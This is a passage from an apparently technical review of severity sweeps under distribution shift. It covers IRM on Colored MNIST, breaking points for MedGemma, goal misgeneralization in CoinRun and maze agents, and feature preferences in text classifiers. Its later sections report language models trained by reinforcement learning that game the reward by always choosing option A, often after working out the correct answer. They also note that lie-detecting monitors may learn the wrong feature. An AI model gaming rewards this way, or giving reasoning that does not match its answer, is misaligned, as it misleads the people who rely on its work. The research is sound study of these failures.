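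The opposite failure occurs when the labels change but the inputs do not. Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, built a simulator from a survey on mental health in technology workplaces. A classifier predicted whether a respondent had sought treatment, partly from how much their condition interfered with work. The simulator gradually weakened the link between interference and treatment without changing how common interference was. The classifier's precision, the share of its positive predictions that were correct, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. Standard monitors of the input data gave no reliable warning, and although one raised alarms at many steps, these were unrelated to the size of the shift. A severity scale based on inputs alone would place the whole sweep near zero.

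### Testing a severity setting by the harm it causes

The most direct way to justify a severity scale is to measure how much accuracy each setting takes away. But defining severity by that loss is circular, because accuracy would then fall with severity by definition. The loss is more useful as a check on settings that the designer chose for other reasons.

In *INCONVENIENT*, Rezaeimanesh, Thind and colleagues (2026) ran such a check on tabular data. Their benchmark contains about 15,500 distorted training sets made from 200 datasets. An algorithm selects examples so that the link between some feature and the target looks too strong, too weak or reversed. The test data always represent the original population, so the sweeps vary only the training data.

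Three settings control severity: the minimum share of the data that the algorithm selects, the importance of the distorted feature, and the size of the change to that feature's coefficient in a linear model. Rezaeimanesh and colleagues consider a setting useful if the loss of performance changes steadily with it and covers a wide range. They measure performance on regression tasks by R², the share of the variation in the target that a model explains.

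Two of the settings passed. With a minimum share of 10%, the models' R² fell by between 0.09 and 0.23, and the loss shrank for every method as the share grew. Distorting the most important features lowered R² by 0.18 to 0.29, compared with less than 0.07 for the least important. Classification tasks showed the same trends.

The size of the coefficient change did not reliably predict the damage to performance, even though it is the most obvious measure of a distortion's strength. In regression, stronger amplification generally did more damage, but stronger weakening did not consistently do so. In classification, amplification showed no consistent trend. This is probably because changing one coefficient disturbs the others. In classification tasks, the other coefficients typically changed by about as much as their original size, so the nominal setting describes only part of the shift the algorithm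 produces.

The result for the minimum share may be partly due to having fewer training examples, which would lower performance even without any distortion. A comparison with random subsets of the same size would show how much of the loss comes from the distortion. The check also covers only the 27 datasets for which the algorithm could produce a training set at every setting.

### Defining a breaking point

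Researchers often summarize a steep curve by its breaking point, the severity at which performance crosses some chosen level. The same data can give very different breaking points depending on what researchers count as success, which level they choose and what they count as a crossing.

In *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, Hao and Floresca (2026) degraded medical images with noise or blur and gave them to MedGemma, a model that answers questions about such images. Severity ranged from 0 for a clean image to 14 for a completely black one. The model could choose from a fixed set of answers or abstain.

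They kept only cases that the model answered correctly and confidently on the clean image, so every curve starts at 100%. They defined the breaking point as the first severity at which the share of correct and confident answers falls to a reference level or below. The reference level is the largest class's share of the test sample, which is what a model would score by always choosing that class. A curve that never falls to this level has no breaking point.

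Their results for HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion photographs, illustrate the calculation. The sample has 346 images, and the largest classes have 64 each, so the reference level is 64/346, or 18.5%. At noise severity 3, only 14.5% of answers are both correct and confident, which is below the reference level, so the breaking point is 3.

Counting every correct answer, regardless of the model's confidence, gives an accuracy of 36.4% at severity 3, well above the reference. Accuracy then falls slowly, to 28.9% at severity 4 and 23.1% at severity 7. It first drops below the reference at severity 10, where it is 18.2%, so the breaking point moves from severity 3 to severity 10.

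The second figure is very sensitive to small changes in the number of correct answers. At severity 10 the model answers 63 images correctly, one fewer than the reference of 64. On a black image the model always gives the same answer, which is the correct label for 64 of the images. The curve therefore flattens out at the reference level, where a few images can change where the curve crosses it. A reference on the steep part of the curve would give a more stable figure.

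Hao and Floresca also report breaking points relative to a different reference, the largest class's share of all cases that passed the initial filter.

| What counts as success | Reference level | Breaking point under noise |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and confident | 18.5% (largest class in the test sample) | 3 |
| Correct | 18.5% | 10 |
| Correct and confident | 75.8% (largest class among all filtered cases) | 1 |
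| Correct | 75.8% | 2 |

The higher reference does not suit this test sample, since always giving the same answer would score at most 18.5% on it. That reference would be reasonable as a minimum standard chosen in advance, but then it should have its own justification.

Even the largest class's share of the answers can be the wrong reference for accuracy. VQA-RAD is a set of radiology images with yes-or-no questions, and half of the sampled answers are "yes", so the reference is 50%. But MedGemma answers 63.3% of the questions correctly when the image is completely black. The wording of the question or a lucky default answer can help. Under noise, accuracy is down to 63.3% at severity 9, and the image then adds nothing to the score. With the 50% reference, the breaking point for correct answers is severity 10.

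The same dataset shows that a crossing can be temporary. As blur increases, accuracy falls to 32.8% at severity 10 and then rises to 63.3% for the black image. Reporting only the first crossing or only the final accuracy would hide part of this pattern. The recovery can't come from recognizing what the image shows, because a black image has no content left to recognize.

Curves can also cross the reference several times by chance. Lafrance and colleagues define a breaking point by a safety threshold of 0.7 precision, 40% above the 0.5 expected from guessing. In one detailed run, precision dips to 0.683 when the simulated link is 15% weaker, then recovers to 0.749 at the next step. Each value is based on about 290 positive predictions, which gives a standard error of roughly 0.03, so the dip could easily be noise.

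A stricter rule, which Lafrance and colleagues use when they estimate uncertainty, avoids such false alarms by requiring three steps in a row below the threshold. In this run, the first such stretch begins at a weakening of 27.5%. Precision then rises above 0.7 once more before staying below it from 37.5% onward. Their headline estimate of about 35%, which comes from a moving average, lies between these values. All three figures are defensible, but a breaking point is hard to interpret without knowing the rule used to find it.

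They also repeated the simulation 50 times with new random samples. The breaking point averaged 32.7%, with a 95% interval from 20.6% to 44.4%, so they treat it as an order-of-magnitude estimate. For the HAM10000 example, Hao and Floresca resampled the images 2,000 times and got a 95% interval that contains only severity 3. That interval is narrow because it covers only the choice of images. It leaves out details of the procedure and the choice of definition, which moved the breaking point anywhere from 1 to 10. In their experiments, adding the noise after resizing the images instead of before shifted breaking points by one or two levels.

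The initial filter may account for part of the steep decline at low severities. When Hao and Floresca listed the possible answers in reverse order, MedGemma was correct and confident on only 39.6% of the same clean HAM10000 images, compared with 100% in the original order. The filter had evidently selected many images that the model only just got right, so almost any small change might have caused some of the same decline.

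The spacing of the levels also limits how precisely the breaking point can be estimated. In the noise experiment by Li and colleagues, the small ERM network's average accuracy falls below 50% between levels 4 and 5, so its breaking point lies at a noise standard deviation between 0.32 and 0.40. Interpolation gives 0.39, but the three runs vary so much at level 5 that at least one must still be above 50% there. Reporting the range and the spread between runs is more honest than reporting only 0.39.

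## Training environments, model selection and control runs

Most of the curves so far describe ordinary training. IRM and related methods are meant to reduce the loss of accuracy under shift by comparing training environments. Their results depend on which environments are used, how the experimenter chooses among several trained models, and routine settings such as batch size.

### What a second environment adds

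If the only training set has a color flip rate of 0.1, no method can tell without outside knowledge whether the label's link to color or its link to shape will later change while the other holds. Both cases produce identical training data, so more images don't help.

A second environment with a flip rate of 0.2 distinguishes the two features, because color's link to the label weakens while shape's stays the same. Concluding that shape is the safer feature still requires assuming that a link that held steady across the training environments will hold elsewhere.

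How the data is split into environments also matters. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that two random halves of one dataset follow the same distribution and so add nothing, while splitting on an arbitrary variable can destroy the link that should stay stable across environments. For instance, if Colored MNIST were split by whether the digit's shape matches the label, shape would predict the label correctly every time in one environment and incorrectly every time in the other.

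A method must also use the difference between environments. ERM pools them and favors color. Minimizing the error in the worse environment does not remove the preference for color. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under technical conditions, the solution is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the environments' errors. Any weighted average of the color-flip rates, 0.1 and 0.2, is below the label-flip rate of 0.25, so color remains the better predictor.

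### The IRM objective

IRM splits a model into a representation φ, which turns the image into features, and a final layer w, which turns the features into a prediction. Writing L_e for the average loss in environment e, the objective is

minimize Σ_e L_e(w ∘ φ) over φ and w, such that w is the best final layer for φ in every training environment e.

For the usual losses, one final layer can be best in every environment only if the average label for a given feature value is the same in every environment. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues check this in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), using a simplified Colored MNIST in which label, shape and color are each +1 or −1. The table applies their formulas to the 2019 settings.

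| What the representation keeps | Average label when it points to +1, p = 0.1 | Same, p = 0.2 | IRM condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color | 0.80 | 0.60 | violated |
| Shape | 0.50 | 0.50 | met |
| Shape and color, both pointing to +1 | 0.93 | 0.85 | violated |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | met |

A final layer that uses color should be more confident in the first environment than in the second, so no single layer is best in both. A representation that discards all information about the image also meets the condition, but its higher loss rules it out. With half the squared error as the loss, always predicting 0 gives a loss of 0.5 per image, while the best shape predictor gives 0.375.

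The exact problem is hard to solve because every candidate representation requires finding the best final layer in each environment. IRMv1 replaces the final layer with multiplication by a single number w, fixed at 1, and penalizes the slope of the loss at that point:

minimize Σ_e [ L_e(φ) + λ × (slope of L_e(w × φ) at w = 1)² ] over φ.

The slope is zero when making all the predictions slightly more or less confident would not reduce the loss. For a predictor that outputs c times the color, the slope under half the squared error is c × (c − 0.8) in the first environment and c × (c − 0.6) in the second. Both slopes are zero only when c = 0. Setting c = 0.7 gives slopes of −0.07 and +0.07. A predictor that outputs 0.5 times the shape has a slope of zero in both environments.

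λ must be large for the objective to favor shape over color. The color predictor with c = 0.7 has a total loss of 0.51 over the two environments, against 0.75 for shape, and its squared slopes add up to only 0.0098, so the objective favors shape over this predictor only when λ exceeds about 24. In the 2019 hyperparameter search, λ started at 1 and later jumped to a random value between 100 and one million.

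### A case where IRMv1 does worse than ERM

The simplified IRMv1 problem has the right solution on the 2019 settings, but Kamath and colleagues found that it can have the wrong one when the labels are less noisy. Their example has 10% label noise and training flip rates of 0.2 and 0.25. The table gives each predictor's output toward the label that the shape suggests, followed by its loss.

| Predictor | Output, shape and color agree | Output, they disagree | Loss at p = 0.2 | p = 0.25 | p = 0.9 |
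|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM, exact | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, λ → ∞ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

On the reversed test set, IRMv1 has a loss of 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ERM, because IRMv1's output depends more on color. Raising λ makes this worse.

The trouble is that IRMv1 tests only one change, scaling the whole output up or down. Reducing the weight on color alone might help in some environment, but the penalty doesn't check that. Léon Bottou, one of the inventors of IRM, supplied a short derivation. Let the predictor be u × shape + v × color, and let a be 1 minus twice the label noise. The slope is zero in two environments with different flip rates only if v = 0 or

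u = 1/(2a) and v² = 1/2 − 1/(4a²).

The second solution exists when label noise is below 14.6% (or above 85.4%). At 10% noise it gives u = 0.625 and v = ±0.33, which are the weights used for the IRMv1 row. Colored MNIST's original 25% noise is therefore outside the range where this failure occurs. With the logistic loss, the limit is about 7.7%.

Adding environments doesn't remove the extra solution, since any two different flip rates already determine the full set of solutions. In the example, IRMv1 yields the color-dependent predictor no matter how many environments with flip rates below 0.28 training includes.

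This failure affects the model's confidence but not its accuracy, so a sweep has to report the loss to detect it. ERM, exact IRM and IRMv1 all follow shape when shape and color disagree, so all three score 90% at every flip rate. When labels are noisy, the extra solution always gives shape more weight than color, because u² is above 1/4, which leaves v² below 1/4.

The effect was weaker with actual neural networks. Kamath and colleagues trained 100 networks per method with random hyperparameters. IRMv1 had clearly lower test loss than ERM on the 2019 settings, and the two did about equally well on the failure case. IRMv1's disadvantage was easiest to see when the network processed digit and color in separate branches and color was the stable feature.

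Sampling error causes a different problem when the penalty is strong. Kamath and colleagues took three environments with 25% label noise and changed each noise and flip rate by at most 0.005 to imitate the randomness of a finite dataset. With an infinitely strong penalty, the only remaining solution was to predict 0 for everything. At smaller values of λ, the changes had little effect. Changes of this size are realistic, because the observed label noise in 25,000 images has a standard error of about 0.003. So λ must be large enough to reject color but small enough to tolerate chance differences, and there is no obvious way to find that range from the training data.

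### How many environments are enough?

Two environments suffice in Colored MNIST partly because only one feature is unstable. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analyze a model with many features. Each feature is a noisy number whose average depends on the label and, for unstable features, also on the environment. If the image is a linear function of these features, exact IRM finds the ideal stable predictor only when there are more environments than unstable features. With fewer environments, the best solution under the IRM objective uses unstable features and has a lower training loss than the stable predictor. Under further conditions, a predictor that uses only unstable features can also have a lower training loss than the stable one.

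By this count, two environments are enough for one unstable dimension, while color plus an independent corner patch would need three. This may be why IRMv1's predictions followed color and patch whenever the two agreed in Bae and colleagues' experiment.

The second result allows any nonlinear relationship between features and image. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only stable features near the training data and behaves like ERM everywhere else. It matches the ideal predictor on nearly all training examples, and its IRM penalty is almost zero. In a test environment far enough from all the training environments, it matches ERM on nearly every example. If the unstable features' correlation with the label also reverses strongly enough, the predictor's error rate can exceed 97%.

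The theorem proves that such a predictor exists, but not that training will find it. The construction also depends on test examples in regions that the training data hardly covered. Colored MNIST has no such examples, because red and green digits with either label appear in both training environments and only their proportions change at test time. A method that succeeds on Colored MNIST could therefore still fail in this way on data where the unstable features take new values.

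### Choosing a model without the test set

Researchers choose each method's settings by comparing trained models on validation data. On images like the training data, color predicts the label better than shape does, so validating on such images selects a model that learned color over one that learned shape. Validating on the test environment, where the correlation between color and label is reversed, selects the model that learned shape, but only because it uses labels that show color has become misleading.

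*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) measured how much this matters. The experiments used the paper's DomainBed software to train nine methods under identical conditions, with 20 random hyperparameter settings per method and test environment, and applied three selection rules to the results. For Colored MNIST, the environments with flip rates 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 each served in turn as the test environment. The table gives the average test accuracy in percent.

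| Validation data | ERM | IRM | Range over nine methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training environments | 52.0 | 51.8 | 51.5–52.0 |
| Each training environment in turn, left out of training | 34.2 | 36.3 | 29.0–42.6 |
| Images from the test environment | 58.5 | 70.2 | 57.6–70.2 |

IRM's scores in the first and third rows come from the same searches, so the selection rule alone raised its average by 18 points. ERM gained only 6.5, probably because few of its settings produce a model that relies on shape. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider selection on the test environment a valid benchmark. When they used it, they tested each of the 20 finished models only once and didn't allow early stopping. They argue that a method is incomplete until its designers specify how to choose its settings.

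ERM's average accuracy of 52% is close to chance only because it combines two very different results. When the test flip rate is 0.1 or 0.2, the training environments include the reversed one, and their pooled flip rate is 0.55 or 0.5. Color is then nearly useless to ERM, and the ideal learner uses shape and scores 75%. The ideal learner follows color only when the test flip rate is 0.9, where it scores 10%. Its average over the three cases is 53.3%, close to ERM's 52%.

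The second rule performs poorly for a related reason. When the test flip rate is 0.1, the rule trains a model on the 0.2 environment and validates it on the 0.9 environment, then does the reverse. Each model learns the color rule of its single training environment and scores 10% or 20% on the other. A setting under which the model learns almost nothing scores about 50%, so the rule selects it. This probably explains why several averages are so low.

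The 2019 comparison also used the test set for model selection. According to Kamath and colleagues, Arjovsky and colleagues chose the IRM settings with the best minimum accuracy over the training and test environments, and chose the ERM settings arbitrarily. When Kamath and colleagues instead picked the IRMv1 network with the lowest training objective, its test loss was notably worse than the loss from always predicting 0.

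A recent result suggests that selecting models on training environments need not lead to collapse. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2026), in *Abduction—Deduction Entanglement*, first train a network by ERM and then adjust its last layer against simulated test distributions that could plausibly arise from the training data. They reach 76.0 ± 0.7% accuracy on the reversed environment when they choose among their own models by training-environment validation. Fourteen earlier methods, including ERM and IRM, score between 9.8% and 10.5%, but those scores come from the published DomainBed tables, not from new runs.

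The 76.0% accuracy is slightly above the 75% expected from perfect digit reading, which could be chance or could mean the model is using color backwards. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim report that many checkpoints had a risk of 0.35–0.42 on training-type data and 0.22–0.30 on reversed data. If risk here means the error rate, as its match with their accuracies suggests, those checkpoints did better when color was reversed. A model using only shape would be wrong on about 25% of images in both cases. Testing the selected models at flip rates of 0.1 and 0.2 as well would show which explanation is right. The published accuracies at those rates come from models trained in different environments.

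A validation set with a flip rate of 0.5 is a useful compromise for benchmark designers. Color is uninformative at that rate, so selecting models on it can't favor overcorrection. However, designers still need to know in advance that color is the unreliable feature.

### Batch size, borrowed settings and network width

Most IRM experiments on Colored MNIST copied the 2019 setup, which computed each weight update from all 50,000 training images. Zhang and colleagues reran seven methods with batches of 1,024 images. The table gives mean accuracy in percent over 19 test flip rates and ten runs.

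| Method | Full batch | Small batch |
|---|---|---|
| IRMv0 | 65.4 | 68.4 |
| IRM-Game | 65.7 | 67.7 |
| IRMv1 | 67.1 | 68.3 |
| REx | 67.4 | 68.4 |
| Fishr | 67.5 | 68.7 |
| SparseIRM | 67.7 | 68.8 |
| BIRM | 67.9 | 68.7 |

IRMv0 penalizes the slope of the loss for every weight in the final layer, while IRMv1 penalizes it for a single multiplier. IRMv0 had the lowest accuracy with full batches but matched IRMv1 with small ones. Small batches reduced the gap between the best and worst methods from 2.5 points to 1.1, so much of the apparent difference between methods came from batch size, which has nothing to do with invariance. Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the randomness of small batches, which helps training escape poor solutions. Small batches also give 49 weight updates per pass through the data instead of one, which could explain part of the gain. Three techniques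 designed to improve large-batch training helped less than small batches did. All seven methods remained more than four points below the grayscale control.

Hyperparameters tuned for one method can also distort a comparison. In *Fishr*, Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2022) ran every method with the settings that worked best for IRM, including a penalty that stays weak until epoch 190 and then jumps. These settings should favor IRM, yet Fishr did better. They also tested each trained network on gray digits.

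| Method | Training accuracy (%) | Reversed test | Gray test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 86.4 | 14.0 | 71.0 |
| IRM | 71.0 | 65.6 | 66.1 |
| REx | 71.7 | 67.2 | 68.6 |
| Fishr on all weights | 69.6 | 71.2 | 70.2 |
| Fishr on the feature extractor | 65.6 | 73.8 | 70.0 |

ERM classifies gray digits more accurately than IRM does, so its 14.0% accuracy on the reversed-color test can't come from a failure to learn shape. The model in the last row has the highest reversed-color accuracy, but its accuracy rises from 65.6% in training to 70.0% on gray digits and 73.8% with color reversed. This suggests that it predicts against the color-label correlation in the training data. On gray digits it is no more accurate than Fishr on all weights, and its 2.6-point lead on the reversed-color test is probably due to overcorrection.

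The 2019 networks had 390 units per hidden layer, and Zhang and colleagues found that nearly all the IRM methods lost accuracy in wider ones. This is probably because a large network can memorize its training labels. Its loss and the slope that IRMv1 penalizes are then both close to zero in every environment, whichever feature the network uses. BIRM and SparseIRM, designed with large networks in mind, were among the methods that lost the least accuracy at widths of 800 or more.

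### Control runs

A low score on a shifted test set has several possible causes besides a learned shortcut. Each control below removes one of them. The expected accuracies are for the 2019 recipe at p_test = 0.9.

| Control | Expected accuracy | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Train and test on grayscale images | up to 75% | The network or dataset is too small for reading digits |
| Give the network only the color | 10% | The program colors images wrongly, or the network can't learn the color rule |
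| Train on colored images with p_train = 0.5 | up to 75% | Colored input makes the digits harder to read |
| Repeat with several random seeds | similar across runs | One lucky or unlucky run produced the result |

The grayscale control alone is not enough, because removing color also changes the input. The 2019 networks received separate red and green channels, so they had to recognize each digit in either channel. Training with color independent of the label keeps this format and removes only the shortcut. DomainBed includes such a run. When the test flip rate is 0.2, the pooled training environments have a flip rate of exactly 0.5, and ERM scores 72.9% in the tables that Jalaldoust and Bareinboim reproduce. The colored format therefore reduces accuracy only slightly, at least for that network.

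The color-only control should score 1 − p_test throughout a test-side sweep, so it can be used to check the flip rates quickly. Kamath and colleagues trained color-only and digit-only networks to see how much results vary when the choice of feature is fixed. They also swapped the roles, making color stable and the digit unstable. A method that succeeds by suppressing color, or easy features in general, should fail after the swap because color is then the feature to keep.

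Seeds should change more than the initial weights. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated their whole study three times with new hyperparameter draws and data splits, because a method can win through a lucky search. The number of runs needed depends on the size of the difference being measured. In the batch-size experiment, individual runs of the IRM methods had a standard deviation of about 0.3 points. With three runs per method, the difference between two methods would have a standard error of about 0.25 points. Three runs are therefore ample for detecting IRMv0's three-point gain but barely enough for the half-point differences among the small-batch results.

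In a training-side sweep, the experimenter must also decide whether to retune hyperparameters at each p_train. Retuning by ordinary held-out accuracy would favor models that use color when p_train is below 0.25 and models that use shape when it is above. This could create a sharp step at 0.25 even if each fixed setting gave a smooth curve. Keeping the settings fixed across the sweep, or validating every model at a flip rate of 0.5, avoids this problem.

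## Sweeps in language models and game-playing agents

The design behind Colored MNIST also works for games and text. The experimenter picks an intended feature and a misleading one, makes them agree in all but a chosen share of the training examples, and tests the model on cases where they disagree. In a game, the intended feature can be an object that earns points, and the misleading feature can be that object's usual location.

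| Task | Intended feature | Misleading feature | Counterexamples in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, a platform game | a coin | the right-hand end of the level | 0 to 20% |
| Three maze games | cheese, or chests to open | a corner, a dish, or keys | 0 to 10%, and 100% |
| Math questions with four options | the correct answer | option A | none |
| Sorting passages of text | for example, code or prose | for example, Spanish or English | none |
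| Completing facts | what the sentence means | its grammatical pattern | none |
| Questions about photographs | the whole scene | a prominent object or setting | 0 to 100% |

Only three of these experiments are sweeps. The others train without counterexamples, so both features fit the training data and the test shows which one the model relies on.

### CoinRun

In CoinRun, a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts an agent's behavior to earn more reward. Reaching the coin earned 10 points, and nothing else earned any. The coin was at the far right of every training level, so going for the coin and simply going right earned the same reward. In the test levels, the coin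 was at a random spot that the agent could reach.

The agents generally avoided the obstacles and ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new setting but acts as if it had a different goal from the one training rewarded.

Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of agents, varying the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin from zero to 20%. They plotted the failure rate against this share but did not list the values. On the plot, agents trained with 2% randomized levels skip the coin roughly a third as often as agents trained with none, and more randomization reduces skipping further.

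When the coin's position is randomized in 2% of training levels, an agent that ignores the coin loses very little reward. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a policy that ignored the coin and moved right got it by accident in 55.5% of the test levels. If it did equally well in the randomized training levels, it would miss the reward in fewer than 1% of all training levels. A loss of about that size was evidently enough to affect training.

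Accidental hits also make the raw success rate misleading. The replication's trained agent, which had never seen a displaced coin, got the coin in 59.1% of the test levels. That is only about 8% of the way from the blind policy's score to a perfect score, and the agent may have beaten the blind policy only because it died and got stuck less often.

### Separating skill from the wrong goal

A low score in CoinRun could mean that the agent plays badly or that it plays well but pursues the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues measured these two failures separately. They counted a capability failure when the agent died or got stuck on levels like those in training, and a goal failure when it reached the end of a test level without getting the coin. Because the two failure rates come from different levels, they and the success rate do not sum to 100%.

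As a baseline, they computed how often an agent would miss the coin if the coin were invisible. This resembles the color-only control for Colored MNIST, since it removes the intended feature and leaves the misleading one. Even agents trained without any randomized coins missed the coin less often than this baseline, so the coin may have influenced them slightly.

They also tested which goal the agent had learned in place of reaching the coin. In training, the coin stood next to a wall, so an agent that had learned to go to the wall would behave just like one that had learned to go right. When they made the wall passable, the agent went through it and kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The network's critic, the part that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The critic had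 thus learned to use the wall as a substitute for the coin, while the part that chooses actions had learned to go right.

Langosco and colleagues formalized the distinction in a simple grid world by comparing a path's probability under a set of goal-seeking policies with its probability under a set of policies that follow arbitrary rules. The probability of being goal-directed was 99.99% for paths that led competently to the wrong place and 7% for paths that wandered after the starting point changed. The calculation becomes intractable in large environments, so the CoinRun results use the simpler counts.

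### Rarer counterexamples

The CoinRun experiments didn't test shares of counterexamples between zero and 2%, the range where accuracy collapses in Biased MNIST. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) covered that range in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, using three maze games and shares from 0.001% to 10%. In one game, cheese is usually in the top left corner, and in another it is usually on a dish. In the third, agents collect keys to open chests. Training levels usually have far more chests than keys, so collecting every key helps there but wastes time in the test levels.

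Ordinary training failed in the corner and key games until counterexamples made up about 10% of levels, but in the dish game about 1% was enough. This may be because the agent has to look for the dish, as it does for the cheese, but not for a fixed corner. CoinRun doesn't fit this explanation well, since the end of the level is also a fixed place, yet 2% helped a great deal. The results do show that a share of counterexamples that is enough in one game may be too small in another.

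Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that rare counterexamples may not be enough to rule out the wrong goal. Suppose the reward in each level lies between 0 and 1, and a share α of training levels are counterexamples. An agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly earns the best possible reward in the other levels and falls short by at most 1 in each counterexample, so its average reward is at most α below the best possible. If training can stop at any agent whose average reward is within ε of the best, it can stop at this agent whenever α ≤ ε. The theorem shows that training can end with the wrong goal, not that it will. Predicting the 10% and 1% thresholds would also require knowing which goals the network learns easily.

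One remedy is to choose training levels by regret, the difference between the agent's reward in a level and the best possible reward there. An agent that heads for the corner has high regret in levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so this procedure selects these counterexamples more often. All the regret-based methods succeeded in the corner game with 1% counterexamples, where ordinary training failed. The most advanced method succeeded in every game at every share of counterexamples above zero when it was given the exact best reward for each level. When it had to estimate the best reward from experience, it did worse than ordinary training in the key game.

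These methods also make the horizontal axis of a sweep harder to interpret, because they raise the share of counterexamples the agent trains on, often far above the share in the original set of levels. Two methods plotted at 1% may therefore have had very different training data.

Designers can vary how far the object moves instead of how often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper, includes a CoinRun agent that could find coins anywhere after training with the coin at varying positions in the last 20% of the level. In a maze, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around one corner, and the agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

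### When the correct answer is always A

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) built a similar test for language models in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned grade-school math problems into four-option multiple-choice questions and trained models by reinforcement learning with the correct answer always at option A. Every reward was correct, but a model could earn it by always choosing A, without doing any math. In the test questions, the correct answer was in a random position. As a control, they trained the same models on the same questions with the options shuffled.

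When trained with shuffled answer positions, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored about 67% and chose A for 33% of the questions. When trained with the correct answer always at A, it scored about 26% and chose A for 99%. The same change in training lowered Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy from 82% to 31%, and the model then chose A 94% of the time.

If A is correct for a quarter of the test questions, a model that picks A 94% of the time can score at most 31%, with 25% from those questions and 6% from the rest. The Llama model scored 31%, so it was nearly always right when it chose another letter.

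The models' written reasoning also shows that they could still do math. They often worked out the correct number and then chose A anyway. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, this happened in 19% of test questions according to a check that compared the final number in the reasoning with the correct one, and in 66% according to a language model judge. The exact rate is uncertain because the two methods differ so widely, but after shuffled training they gave only 0% and 6%.

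The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly avoided the shortcut and kept their high accuracy. Size alone doesn't explain this, since accuracy collapsed in Llama 3.1-8B but not always in smaller models from other families.

The preference for A sometimes spread to unrelated questions. Given a choice between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work, the 1.5-billion-parameter model chose killing in 84% of 50 samples when that was option A, and in none when it was option B. Without testing both orders, a researcher could easily mistake the first result for evidence that the model's values had changed.

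Mishra and colleagues tested only the extreme case, in which every training answer is A, and they list this as a limitation. A sweep could easily use the same questions and raise the share of training answers other than A from zero to 75%, the neutral value at which all four options can be equally common.

### Pitting two text features against each other

When training contains no counterexamples, the outcome depends on the learner. In another of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, agents trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. In a later replication with more than 1,000 agents, changing only the random seed could change such a preference.

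Preferences between text features seem more regular. Researchers have measured them for 37 features, such as language, formality, use of numbers and whether a passage contains a lie. For each pair of features, they trained a classifier on two of the four possible combinations, such as Spanish code labeled X and English prose labeled Y, then tested it on the other two. If the classifier labels Spanish prose X and English code Y, it is classifying by language.

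To score a contest, they take the classifier's log-odds in favor of one feature's answer and average them over the two test combinations. Any general lean toward the label X cancels out in this average. They then give each feature a single number, its strength, chosen by least squares so that

score of feature 1 against feature 2 ≈ strength of feature 1 − strength of feature 2.

Chess ratings work similarly. If two features had strengths of 5 and 2, the predicted log-odds that the classifier follows the stronger one would be 3, which is a probability of about 95%.

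To test the ratings, the researchers left out one pair at a time, fitted the strengths to the rest and predicted the missing result. They predicted the winner correctly in 92.4% of pairs for a fine-tuned 1.7-billion-parameter language model and in 96.5% for linear probes on the model's internal activations. Guessing would give 50%.

Language was among the strongest features, as was text with letters swapped for numerals. Lying, harmful advice and flattery of the user were among the weakest. A monitor trained to detect lies could therefore instead detect some other property that the lying examples share. Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually moved the fine-tuned model toward it but hardly affected the probes.

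A single rating per feature cannot fully predict which feature a model learns, because the result also depends on how the features are paired. The fine-tuned model learned mood when confident passages were happy and hedged ones sad, but it learned confidence when the pairing was reversed. The ratings also depend on the method, and those for fine-tuning correlate only weakly with those for probes. The researchers did not review the experiment code in detail, and they estimate about an 80% chance that their overall conclusions are right.

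The two features always agreed in training, so the strengths don't show how many counterexamples it would take to reverse a preference. A larger difference in strength should require more counterexamples, and a sweep over a few dozen pairs could test that.

### Sentence patterns and subjects

A misleading cue can be as abstract as the order of the parts of speech. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-2 language models to complete facts, such as naming the country associated with Paris. The facts came from four subject areas: places, people, organizations and creative works. In training, each area had its own sentence pattern, and the neutral wording stated only that one thing was associated with another. The researchers then tested the models on facts from one area written in another area's pattern.

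The table gives accuracy in percent for the instruction-tuned models. The middle column is for sentences with the same meaning but a new structure.

| Model size (parameters) | Pattern from training | Paraphrase | Another area's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 93 | 53 | 42 |
| 7 billion | 92 | 75 | 51 |
| 13 billion | 94 | 84 | 40 |

Shaib and colleagues emphasize the fall from the first column to the last, but any unfamiliar wording might cause part of it. The paraphrases give a rough estimate of how much. The smallest model loses 40 points when only the wording is new and 51 when the pattern comes from another area, so most of its loss may have nothing to do with the link between pattern and subject. The largest model loses 10 and 54 points in the same two cases. The evidence for a learned link is therefore much stronger in the largest model than in the smallest.

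Accuracy depended surprisingly little on the sentence's meaning as long as its pattern stayed the same. It was still 90 to 93% when the researchers replaced key words with their opposites. Memorized pairs such as Paris and France could explain that result, but not why using another area's pattern lowers accuracy so much.

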